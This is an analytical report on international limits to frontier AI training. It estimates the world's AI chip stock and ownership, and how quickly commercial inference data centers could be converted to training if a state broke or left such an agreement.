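# Civilian AI Computing Power and Talent as a Base for Rebuilding Frontier AI Under Training Limits

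## What a limit on AI training leaves in place

A training limit forbids or caps the training of new artificial intelligence (AI) models above a stated amount of computation, but lets people keep using existing models. Several research groups want governments to adopt such a limit by international agreement, chiefly because they fear that humans could lose control of more capable models. The limit would leave in place most of what training needs, because chips, data centers and engineers would still have lawful commercial work to do. Together these make up the civilian base. A government that left the agreement, or cheated on it, could move them back to training frontier models, the most capable of their day, in a process called conversion. The speed of conversion matters to every other party because it determines how long they would have to notice and respond.

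### Training, inference and the chips they share

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very large file of numbers, called weights, together with a recipe for combining them with whatever a user types in. Training sets the weights, starting with pre-training, in which the developer has the model predict each next fragment of a huge amount of text and, after every batch, adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved its predictions. Post-training then refines the model for particular work such as writing code, often by having it attempt tasks and reinforcing the attempts that succeed. Recent gains in ability come increasingly from post-training, according to Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of this year's international scientific assessment. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests, which leaves the weights unchanged.

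Training and inference both consist mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers, so the same chips can do both. Computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). As a rough rule, the usual designs need six FLOP per weight per fragment of text for training and two for inference. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion fragments therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

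*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause between two rival countries, treats a laboratory's computing power as a single pool divided among serving customers, capability research and safety research. A laboratory that stops serving customers can therefore use the chips it used for them to do research.

Training requires more communication between chips than answering users' requests does. One server, or a handful, can answer a request, but a training run across thousands of chips must repeatedly combine the corrections that all of them have worked out. Training therefore depends heavily on the interconnect, the fast links between chips and servers inside a data center. A data center with the right chips but poor links between them is much less suitable for training.

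Companies also add chips for reasons other than training, and a training limit would not affect that demand. Many developers now use extra computation when a model answers, so that it can work longer on a hard problem, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

### One proposed limit

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization in Berkeley, has drafted an agreement in full treaty form. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote it for MIRI's Technical Governance Team. By superintelligence they mean AI far better than humans at all mental work, and they expect it to bring a serious risk of human extinction. The United States and China would lead the agreement and draw in other states. Its main numbers are these:

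| Quantity | Level | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Any training run | above 10^22 FLOP | The developer reports it in advance; US and Chinese inspectors must approve it and may monitor it |
| Post-training, including any further training of models older than the agreement | above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Any training run | above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| A cluster of chips | above 16 H100-equivalents | The state registers it and places it in a declared, monitored facility |

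An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. Scher and colleagues convert other chips to H100-equivalents by their speed at 16-bit precision, which is 990 trillion FLOP/s for an H100. The H100 runs about twice as fast at 8 bits, which represent each number less precisely. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory.

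The limit on clusters reinforces the limit on training. Sixteen H100s working in 8-bit at half their top speed would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so an undeclared cluster of lawful size is poorly suited to breaking the ban. At the same settings, a declared commercial data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents would pass 10^24 FLOP in under three hours. Real training jobs scale less neatly, but the run would still be short after any plausible correction. Because large sites already have enough chips to break the ban, enforcement there depends on inspectors and technical restrictions.

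The draft also keeps those sites running. Owners keep their data centers, companies can go on serving the models they already had, and factories can go on making AI chips as long as inspectors can track the chips. Inspectors would have continuous access, with cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and the right to have declared jobs rerun as a check. They could also require slow cabling, because Scher and colleagues note that training with 2025 algorithms needs far more bandwidth than inference. Where these measures don't give enough assurance, the chips must be switched off.

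Two of the draft's assumptions are out of date. Its thresholds come from mid-2025, when 10^24 FLOP was a little less than the roughly 3 × 10^24 used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art. MIRI estimates that about 30 models exceeded 10^25 FLOP as of 2025. Scher and colleagues also judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough for their everyday use to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. That judgment is harder to defend now that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI tools as a routine part of AI development, where they write training code and generate training data. Some of the work that a training limit is meant to stop would continue legally as inference.

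No agreement of this kind is in force. When Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) republished the proposal under the same title in July 2026, they still wrote that the political will for it did not exist. Talks have begun between the United States and China, which agreed in September to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). At their meeting in Shenzhen in November, President Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while President Xi called for the technology to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). They agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military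 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), but this falls far short of an agreement to count chips.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project that Semafor has covered, offers an alternative to MIRI's design. It argues for a temporary US–Chinese pause in frontier research. As Gan outlines it, the two countries reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 with AI at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Inspectors count chips and audit data centers throughout. A five-year pause like this would also leave a large commercial industry in place.

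### Civilian industry as a reserve

Military planners have long counted civilian factories as part of a country's strength. In February 1942, American car makers stopped building civilian cars on government orders and switched to trucks, tanks, aircraft engines and guns. They already had the workers, machine tools and suppliers. The change was slower than is often believed, and some of the most famous output came from new plants. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941 and did not reach a bomber an hour until 1944. American planners of the early Cold War used the term "mobilization base" for industry that operates commercially in peacetime and that the state counts on for war.

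The civilian base under a training limit is a mobilization base in this sense, whether or not anyone plans it as one. It gives its host a latent capability, which is the ability to make a forbidden thing soon without having made it. The comparison with 1942 may understate how easily this base could be converted. A car plant needed new tooling before it could make aircraft engines, while an AI chip can switch from answering questions to training without any. Everything around the chip might need to change, including the interconnect, the software and the staff.

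Scher and colleagues concede that if a country decided to break the agreement, the chips it had kept might let it move quickly and leave others little time to stop it. If the world had scrapped its AI chips and the factories that make them, the same country might need a decade or more. They would still keep the chips, because the services the chips provide are valuable and because they think inspectors can track the hardware and governments will enforce the rules. That choice is defensible, but it gives up the longer delay that scrapping the hardware would provide and relies instead on detection and response, whose reliability needs to be tested.

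### Rebuilding against response

The test compares two lengths of time. Rebuilding time runs from the decision to leave or break the limit to a working frontier model; other writers say reconstitution time or breakout time. An agreement is exposed when

rebuilding time < time to detect + time to decide + time to respond.

Warning time is the rebuilding time left after others have detected the effort. If they need longer than that to decide and respond, detection comes too late to help.

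Gan formally models a leading country that has paused AI training and a follower that secretly resumes it. The leader is safe if the time it takes to detect the violation and respond is shorter than the time the follower needs to catch up. It is also safe if the pause was due to end before the follower could catch up. In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up if it resumes at the start of the pause. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their computing power every six months, so a follower that resumes later catches up faster. It needs 8.61 months if it resumes after one year and 5.74 if it resumes after two. An inspection system that takes ten months to find a violation therefore passes the test at the start of the pause but fails it a year later.

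Gan stresses that these figures are illustrative, and they favor the defender in one respect, because the worked example assumes no response delay. If the leader needed three months to restart, it would have to detect within 2.74 months a breakout that began at the two-year mark. The example is also sensitive to how much computing power the follower can use. A follower still six months behind, but with as much computing power as the leader, would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12.

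Deterrence requires less than this. Under the payoffs Gan assumes, a 32 percent chance of catching a violation in time is enough to make cheating not worthwhile at the start of the pause. But a government that cheated anyway would then succeed about two times in three, so this chance of detection offers little reassurance to anyone who thinks the result could be a catastrophe.

The time needed to decide and respond is the hardest to estimate. Under the MIRI draft, an accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. Further action then goes to a council that acts by consensus and whose only initial members are the United States and China. If one of them is the suspect, the other will probably have to act alone. The draft permits this, starting with sanctions and allowing cyber or military attacks on data centers as a last resort. No one knows how long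 a president or a politburo would take to order such action. In Gan's model, the wronged country responds more mildly, by restarting its own frontier program. It would need its own civilian base to do so quickly, so the same base that makes cheating easier also makes this response more credible.

A state can also leave openly, so no one has to detect its departure. Scher and colleagues ask for 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must give up or destroy its large clusters. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about that long. Finke is considering an outsider that has obtained chips but still has to build a data center for them. A country with working commercial data centers can skip that construction, so four months may not be safe in its case.

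### Three goals, three clocks

How long rebuilding takes depends on the goal. The least ambitious goal is to train a model that exceeds the legal limit. A large data center can do this in hours once the training run is ready to start. No foreign ministry can respond that quickly, but it may not need to. Scher and colleagues set the ban at 10^24 FLOP because they expected models of that size not to be dangerous, so a breach on this scale matters mostly as evidence of intent.

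Regaining the frontier as it stood when the limit began takes a bigger training run, along with the data, the code and people who know how to use them. The computing alone need not take long. At the idealized rate used above, 100,000 H100-equivalents would perform 10^25 FLOP in a little over a day, though the largest runs are bigger than that. A company that owned a frontier model when the limit took effect still owns it and may still be selling access to it, so it only has to recover its ability to train. For a country that was behind, reaching the old frontier would be a real gain, and Gan's catch-up time measures how long that takes.

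Moving beyond the old frontier takes research as well as chips, and the length of this stage is the least certain of all the stages. It can also change whether a breakout counts as a success. Suppose the follower in Gan's example cheats from the first day while the leader observes the full 36-month pause. The follower overtakes the frozen frontier, but the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. Whether the breakout is decisive or a failure then depends on whether a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because its holder can use it against the other side, or only the final milestone counts.

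Finke points out that a cap on training computation alone does not stop progress, because better data and algorithms keep increasing what a given amount of computation can achieve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability has fallen threefold each year, and they would restrict research for that reason. At that pace, if a model took 10^25 FLOP to train when the limit began, an equally capable model would fit under the 10^24 ceiling a little over two years later. A developer could then match part of the old frontier without converting any chips.

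## Counting the world's AI chips and who controls them

Regaining more of the old frontier than that takes chips. No government publishes a register of AI chips, and most makers don't disclose how many they sell. The best public count is an estimate by the research group Epoch AI, based largely on company accounts. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which 12 to 16 million were probably running. Under a training limit, inspectors would need an independent count of this kind to check what states declared.

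### From company accounts to working chips

Nvidia accounts for more than 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip production*. The company reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter. To estimate how many chips were sold, Epoch AI splits that revenue among Nvidia's chip models, relying mostly on what managers tell investors, and divides each part by an estimated price. The revenue was $111 billion in the nine months to October 2025. Estimated prices that year ranged from about $11,000 for the H20, a slowed-down chip made for China, to $38,000–$49,000 for the B300, then the newest model.

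Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation (Hopper) and 3 million of the next (Blackwell), excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8 percent higher for Hopper and 15 percent lower for Blackwell. The Blackwell gap matters more because each of those chips has the power of about 2.5 H100s. If Huang's numbers are right, the model's total is too low by a little under a million H100-equivalents.

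Other makers' chips are harder to count. Epoch AI estimates the number of TPUs, the chips Google designs, from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them. For Huawei, it relies on outside analysts, whose estimates for 2025 ranged from 200,000 chips (the US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis). Indirect estimates can be far off. Epoch AI first estimated, largely from the size of Amazon's data centers, that the company had 2.5 million of its Trainium2 chips, but Amazon then disclosed that it had 1.4 million.

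To add up such different chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts each one to H100-equivalents by dividing its top speed at 8-bit precision by an H100's. On this scale, a Huawei Ascend 910C counts as 0.76, a Trainium2 as 0.66 and an H20 as 0.15. MIRI's draft agreement uses 16-bit speed instead. This section uses 8-bit H100-equivalents unless otherwise stated.

Chips that have been sold may not be running yet. Nvidia books revenue when it delivers to the first customer, often a company that assembles servers, and the servers then have to reach a data center and go into service. Epoch AI accounts for this delay by estimating the number of running chips from earlier sales. If installation takes one quarter, the chips running at the end of 2025 were those sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100-equivalents. If it takes two quarters, the figure is about 12 million. CoreWeave's experience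 supports the higher figure. The company, which rents out AI chips, needed about three months for installation in early 2025 but only weeks by the end of the year.

The remaining 4 to 8 million H100-equivalents were with assemblers, in transit or waiting for power. They are also part of the civilian base, but inspections built around declared data centers would miss them until they arrived. Epoch AI's count also excludes stock that Nvidia had not yet sold or delivered, which was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025.

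These totals are now almost a year old. *The Epoch Brief* reported in November that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), which means quarterly sales double every nine months (Josh You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). Sales in the last quarter of 2025 were about 4 million H100-equivalents. If sales kept to this trend, total sales reached just under 40 million by the end of September 2026 and will be about 49 million by the end of December. If chips start running one quarter after they are sold, about 39 million would be running at the end of December. These estimates extrapolate from Epoch AI's figures, and a slow or fast quarter could move them by several million.

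### Owners and users

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reported that Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total, with almost 4 million of those in TPUs. Meta had about 2.3 million. CoreWeave, at about 850,000, was probably the largest owner of Nvidia chips outside the five. All five are American, so the US government could inspect or commandeer most of the world's AI chips by dealing with five companies.

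The companies that train the best-known models own few of these chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, and Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory get a share of what their parent companies hold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates separately how much the five best-equipped frontier developers were using in December 2025, for research, training and inference together:

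| Developer | H100-equivalents used (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI's figure is the best supported. The company disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this into chips using the mix that Nvidia was selling at the time. A second calculation, based on the $16.3 billion OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025, gives 1.64 million. Anthropic's figure depends on a memo to investors in which OpenAI, its rival, estimated Anthropic's capacity. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because neither Google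 nor Meta discloses how it divides its chips.

The medians add up to 6.1 million, or 38 percent of the chips running if installation takes one quarter and 51 percent if it takes two. Epoch AI concludes that the five probably used less than half. That is a fair reading given how fast CoreWeave was installing chips, though the share would be slightly over half if the longer delay was typical. Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI probably excludes the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's customers, which could raise OpenAI's total by as much as a quarter.

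With the shorter delay, that leaves roughly 10 million H100-equivalents in other hands. Google and Meta use many of them outside their frontier laboratories, in the recommender systems that choose which posts, videos and advertisements people see. Some of these systems now use large transformers, the same type of neural network as a chatbot, and need the same chips. Outside analysts thought that recommender systems used about half of Meta's AI computing power in mid-2025. Google has said that about half of its AI computing power goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies that pay to use Google's models.

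Smaller users make up the rest, including second-rank developers of language models, companies running models whose weights anyone can download, and groups working on video, biology or robots. Tesla reported 120,000 H100-equivalents for developing its driving software. Epoch AI does not attempt a full breakdown, and its *AI Chip Owners* describes the ranking of the large owners' uses as quite unclear. An agreement that monitored only the famous laboratories would probably have missed more than half of civilian AI computing power in 2025, including millions of chips at the companies that run two of those laboratories.

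Control over the use of chips can also change hands quickly. By May 2026, Anthropic had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI. The deal gave a frontier developer a large amount of new capacity but would not have changed a count of chips by owner.

The largest developers are also using a growing share of the world's AI computing power. Josh You writes in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on computing is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. In May, Epoch AI expected each company's computing power to grow about fourfold during 2026. At that rate, the two would be using about 12 million of the roughly 39 million H100-equivalents running at the end of the year, or 30 percent, up from 18 percent a year earlier. The share used by all five frontier developers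 may now be close to half.

### The United States, China and everyone else

About 72 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, Bogaart and colleagues report from Epoch AI's data on chip imports. An earlier survey of large clusters, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), found 75 percent in the United States and 15 percent in China. The newer figures leave about 18 percent for all other countries, nearly twice China's share. Some of that belongs to American companies with data centers abroad, and some to projects that governments have promoted in countries such as Canada, France and Singapore. A limit that bound only the United States and China would not cover chips in other countries unless those countries joined or, for American-owned chips, the owners also complied abroad.

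Counting by owner gives China a smaller share. Chinese companies held just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, or a little more than a million H100-equivalents. China's own statistics roughly agree. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives an official figure of 788 × 10^18 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision for June 2025 and a forecast of 1,037 × 10^18 for the end of the year. At the H100's 16-bit speed, these equal about 800,000 and 1.05 million H100s. The New York Times, as quoted in the newsletter *Weekly*, put Chinese companies' holdings at 1.16 million, but it drew partly on Epoch AI, so this is not an independent check.

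China's 5 percent share does not include smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of US export controls. Officially, China had bought only about 400,000 H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips since 2022. Adding the smuggled chips would raise China's share to between 7 and 13 percent. Trade statistics also suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Chinese companies also rent American chips in data centers outside China, which US rules allowed as of early 2026. Those chips count toward the cloud company that owns them. China's government would have little power to seize them in a breakout, and the host country could cut off access.

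The gap is also large at single sites. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the biggest in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimated its size from satellite images. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units on and around the buildings, calculated how much heat these could remove, and used that to estimate how much power the computers could draw. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, and three of them were running. Cottier and Bye then assumed the buildings were full of the chips that Huawei was selling four months before each one opened. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, worth 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000.

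SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, has roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents, about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger. That is about as much as all Chinese companies officially owned at the end of 2025. Cottier and Bye thought only two of the other Chinese sites they examined were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Horinger site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

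Chinese production will not close the gap soon. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. Larger legal imports could narrow the gap faster, since the US government has licensed sales to China of the H200, a chip several times as powerful as the H20. Although China is far behind in total computing power, a single site the size of Horinger could break the MIRI draft's ban within hours.

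### How far off the count could be

For most individual chip types, Epoch AI's 90 percent range runs from about two-thirds to one and a half times its central estimate. This is accurate enough to show how large the civilian base is and roughly who holds it, but far too coarse to reveal a hidden cluster. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be half of one percent of the chips sold by the end of 2025, and the range for smuggled chips alone spans 13 times that number. Inspectors would have to track chips individually to notice a loss of that size.

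Converting chips to H100 equivalents at 8-bit or 16-bit speed usually gives similar results, because most chips, like the H100, run about half as fast at 16 bits. The choice matters for older chips that run no faster with 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI compares their 16-bit speed with the H100's 8-bit speed, so AMD's MI250X counts as 0.19 of an H100, compared with about 0.39 if both were measured at 16 bits. A worse error would be to divide China's official 16-bit total by the H100's 8-bit speed, which would understate the country's computing power by half.

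Retired chips are a smaller source of error, because sales have grown so fast that old chips make up little of the total. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips, and the useful life of an AI chip is disputed, with three to six years a common range. In Epoch AI's quarterly data, chips sold in 2022 and 2023 total about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Removing all of them would lower the total for the end of 2025 by 8 percent.

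Peak speed is also a poor guide to how well a chip serves users. A chip has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each new fragment of text, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The H20, for example, has 15 percent of an H100's computing power but larger and faster memory, so it is much more useful for inference than its computing power suggests.

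FLOP/s is the better measure for estimating how fast a country could rebuild, because training depends more on arithmetic than inference does. A count based on inference performance would make a country with many H20s look much better prepared for training than it is. FLOP/s still gives only an upper bound, because the number of chips that could work together on one training run depends on the sites they are in.

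### Growth under a training limit

The world's stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and roughly tripled in 2025. It doubles every seven to eight months, somewhat slower than the six months Gan assumes. Even at this slower pace, a secret program would catch up faster the later it started.

Suppose that a limit on training alone takes effect with 50 million H100-equivalents sold, close to the extrapolated total for the end of 2026. The table compares continued tripling with a case in which the industry stops growing and goes on selling 40 million a year, about the rate that the trend implies for late 2026:

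| Years after the limit begins | Stock triples every year | Annual sales stay flat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 million | 50 million |
| 1 | 150 million | 90 million |
| 2 | 450 million | 130 million |
| 3 | 1,350 million | 170 million |

Three years of tripling is unlikely. Spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output, and the recent growth in computing power has required spending to rise by about 70 percent a year. Three more years at that rate would bring it to nearly $5 trillion. Epoch AI doubts that such growth can continue unless AI greatly speeds up the economy. But even without a new boom, the flat case more than triples the base in three years, before subtracting chips that wear out.

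Whether sales would hold up depends on how much demand comes from training and research. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its computing power for research and training and half for inference. If the other four leading developers did the same, research and training at the five companies took about 3 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents then running, or about a fifth. A stock that triples every year adds that much in under three months. According to Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, customers were also short of capacity, as demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

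Sales could plausibly fall anyway. Companies order chips years ahead partly because they expect better models to bring in more customers, and a training limit would remove that expectation. Chips and software that serve more users with the same FLOP/s would also reduce the need for new purchases. But sales would have to fall a long way before the stock of chips stopped growing, because old chips would remain useful for inference under a training limit. If sales stayed flat and China kept its present share of about 10 percent, China would have 13 million H100-equivalents after two years, more than the low estimate for all the chips running in the world at the end of 2025.

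## Turning a data center that serves users into one that trains models

How much of its computing power a country could turn to training, and how soon, depends on who controls the chips and how well they are linked. To convert a data center, an operator has to gain control of it, move its customers off, link its servers for training, supply data and software, and test the system until it runs reliably. At a site designed for training, most of this could take days or weeks. A site designed only to answer requests might need months of network work before it could pre-train a large model, but it could help much sooner with reinforcement learning, the kind of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the successful attempts.

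### Getting control of the chips

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies, but a developer can switch the rented servers it operates itself from serving users to training. It can't switch the servers that Amazon, Google or Microsoft run to sell access to its models. According to Epoch AI, these made up roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's computing power in 2025. Anthropic may come to rely less on cloud companies. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports, citing the company's stock-market filing, that it plans to set up its own data centers.

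The best-documented transfer of a large site is Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 from SpaceX, which had acquired xAI. Anthropic badly needed the chips. Its chief executive said in Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) that it had planned for tenfold growth in 2026, but that its revenue and usage grew at an annual rate of 80-fold in the first quarter. On May 6, Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced that it would get the site's entire capacity, more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, "within the month". According to SpaceX's filing, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes, capacity would build up through May and June, but that schedule covered a larger package that included part of Colossus 2. Control of more than 200,000 chips can therefore pass from one company to another in a month or two when both want the deal.

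The rental is weaker evidence about converting a data center to training, because xAI had built Colossus 1 for training and Anthropic took it over to serve subscribers. Anthropic also already ran its models on Nvidia chips, so it didn't have to adapt them to unfamiliar hardware. No conversion of similar size from serving to frontier training is as well documented.

An owner that has rented out its chips may have to wait to get them back. Under the original terms of its computing deal with SpaceX, Anthropic would pay nearly $45 billion over three years, and either side could leave on 90 days' notice (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). The companies have since enlarged the deal to as much as $120.5 billion. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings and finds that neither side can now give notice before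 January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. If SpaceX had decided in early December 2026 to take the chips back, it would have had to wait about four months for the first of them, unless it broke the contract or Anthropic agreed to leave early.

SpaceX told the US securities regulator that it could easily redeploy the capacity it rents to Anthropic to other customers or use it for its own models. It had reason to make this sound easy, because it was arguing that its business did not depend on Anthropic. Using the chips for its own models would also mean losing a lot of rent. Anthropic's payments should reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, and Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October for another 110,000 chips. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that SpaceX now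 earns more than half its revenue by renting out AI computing power, and that Elon Musk has sidelined some of the company's own AI projects. Under a training limit, rents like these would give owners a strong reason to keep their chips in lawful use.

A government can override these contracts. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government put its own orders ahead of those of a company's other customers, though it is less clear that the act would cover taking over data centers outright. China's National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 allows the state to requisition civilian equipment and facilities. In an emergency, either government could probably gain control of large sites in days and settle compensation later. It could also take the servers that cloud companies run for developers, which a developer could not take over on its own.

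A company acting alone would lose revenue from the start. If it rented its servers, it would also have to hide the work from their owner or persuade the owner to join in. It could move quickly only with chips it operates itself. Google, Meta and SpaceX own large numbers of chips and would face fewer obstacles than OpenAI or Anthropic, although Google and SpaceX have promised many of theirs to customers. A government could avoid the legal delay through requisition, but it would still need the companies' engineers to do the technical work.

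### Moving customers off

Once the operator has control, it can empty a server quickly by sending it no new requests and waiting for current ones to finish. It then loads different software. Most answers take seconds or minutes, though an AI agent working on a long task may need hours. Customers are a bigger constraint than the technology, because they have built products on the service and may have contracts that guarantee access.

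xAI has shown how little notice a company may give. One customer complained that xAI was shutting down a model, Grok 4.1 Fast, with less than two weeks' notice, soon after the customer had paid to move to it, according to Willison, who wondered whether the model had been running on Colossus 1. A company that wanted to keep its customers would need longer, or would take only part of its capacity. A government that had decided to break an agreement could cut off service the same day, at the price of making its intentions obvious.

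Moving small numbers of servers between serving and training is an old idea. *Aryl* (2022) presents software that lends idle inference servers to training jobs. Differences between chips limited this lending, because the company whose records the paper uses trained mainly on Nvidia's V100 and served users mainly on the much weaker T4. Up to 21 percent of the training jobs had no particular chip specified and could run on either. The H100 and its successors do both kinds of work well, so this mismatch is less common in newer data centers.

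### Linking the servers

Training and inference differ most in how much separate copies of a model need to communicate. A large model does not fit on one chip, so in both training and inference, each copy runs on dozens or even hundreds of chips that constantly exchange intermediate results. During inference, the copies don't need to contact each other because each one answers its own users. During training, each copy processes different text and calculates a correction for every weight. All the copies must combine their corrections before they start the next step, or they would become different models.

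Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the difference for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. They compare training and inference by the traffic in and out of a node, a closely linked group of chips such as a rack of 72. In training, the node must send and receive a full set of corrections at every step. Each set is 1.34 terabytes at two bytes per weight, so a 10-second step requires about 2.7 × 10^11 bytes per second. For inference, they assume that each chip handles about 10,000 fragments of text per second at two bytes each, so the 72 chips together need only about 1.4 × 10^6 bytes per second. Training therefore needs on the order of 100,000 times as much bandwidth between nodes.

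These figures depend on the assumptions. Steps of 100 seconds, for example, would cut the training traffic to a tenth, but the gap is large enough that an error of this size would not change the conclusion. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also measured traffic between two small servers with two Nvidia A100 chips each. Training averaged about 1 gigabyte per second in one comparison and 2 to 3 in others, while text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes per second. Tests on four chips can't show how a commercial data center would behave, but they support the basic contrast between training and inference.

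Each test server had a single 100-gigabit link, which carries at most 12.5 gigabytes per second in each direction. At that speed, one exchange of corrections for the 671-billion-weight model would take 107 seconds. If the chips waited for it to finish, a 10-second step would take almost two minutes, and the chips would be idle more than 90 percent of the time. Low-communication training can reduce this loss, and inspectors could increase it by deliberately limiting bandwidth. Even without such limits, an operator that wanted to pre-train a large model on these servers would have to improve the network first or use low-communication training.

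The construction of Colossus 1 suggests how fast such a conversion could go. xAI built the first phase, with about 100,000 chips, in 122 days (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, SemiAnalysis, 2025), and Nvidia said at the time that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. Epoch AI estimates that the second 100,000 chips were running by about February 2025, roughly five months after the first. A team that already had the switches, cables and network cards could probably link the chips in an existing building in weeks. Ordering the parts could add months, and a country cut off from foreign suppliers might wait longer.

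Colossus 1 also shows how the network can limit a site's usefulness. The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* reports that SpaceX had wanted to train its most advanced Grok models across Colossus 1 and two other campuses more than 10 miles away, but delays on the links and the site's aging network got in the way. Another problem was that Colossus 1 had different chips from the newer sites. Musk said SpaceX rented out Colossus 1 because it had already moved training to Colossus 2. Both accounts could be true, and neither means that Colossus 1 can't train models, since the reported trouble was in joining it to the other campuses. Ontiveros and colleagues called it the largest single cluster in full operation in September 2025, leaving aside Google, which trains across several sites.

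### Which hardware is easiest to convert

There is no public count of the world's AI chips by how they are linked, but they fall roughly into four groups. The times below are estimates that assume the operator already controls the chips and has working training software.

| Hardware | What it lacks for frontier pre-training | Time to convert |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-use clusters built for training | Little or nothing | Days to weeks |
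| Large linked racks | Fast links between racks, at some sites | Weeks with the parts on hand, otherwise months |
| Isolated inference servers | Fast links between servers | Months, but days for a supporting role in reinforcement learning |
| Inference-only chips | Hardware suited to calculating and combining corrections | Impractical, but days to weeks for the supporting role |

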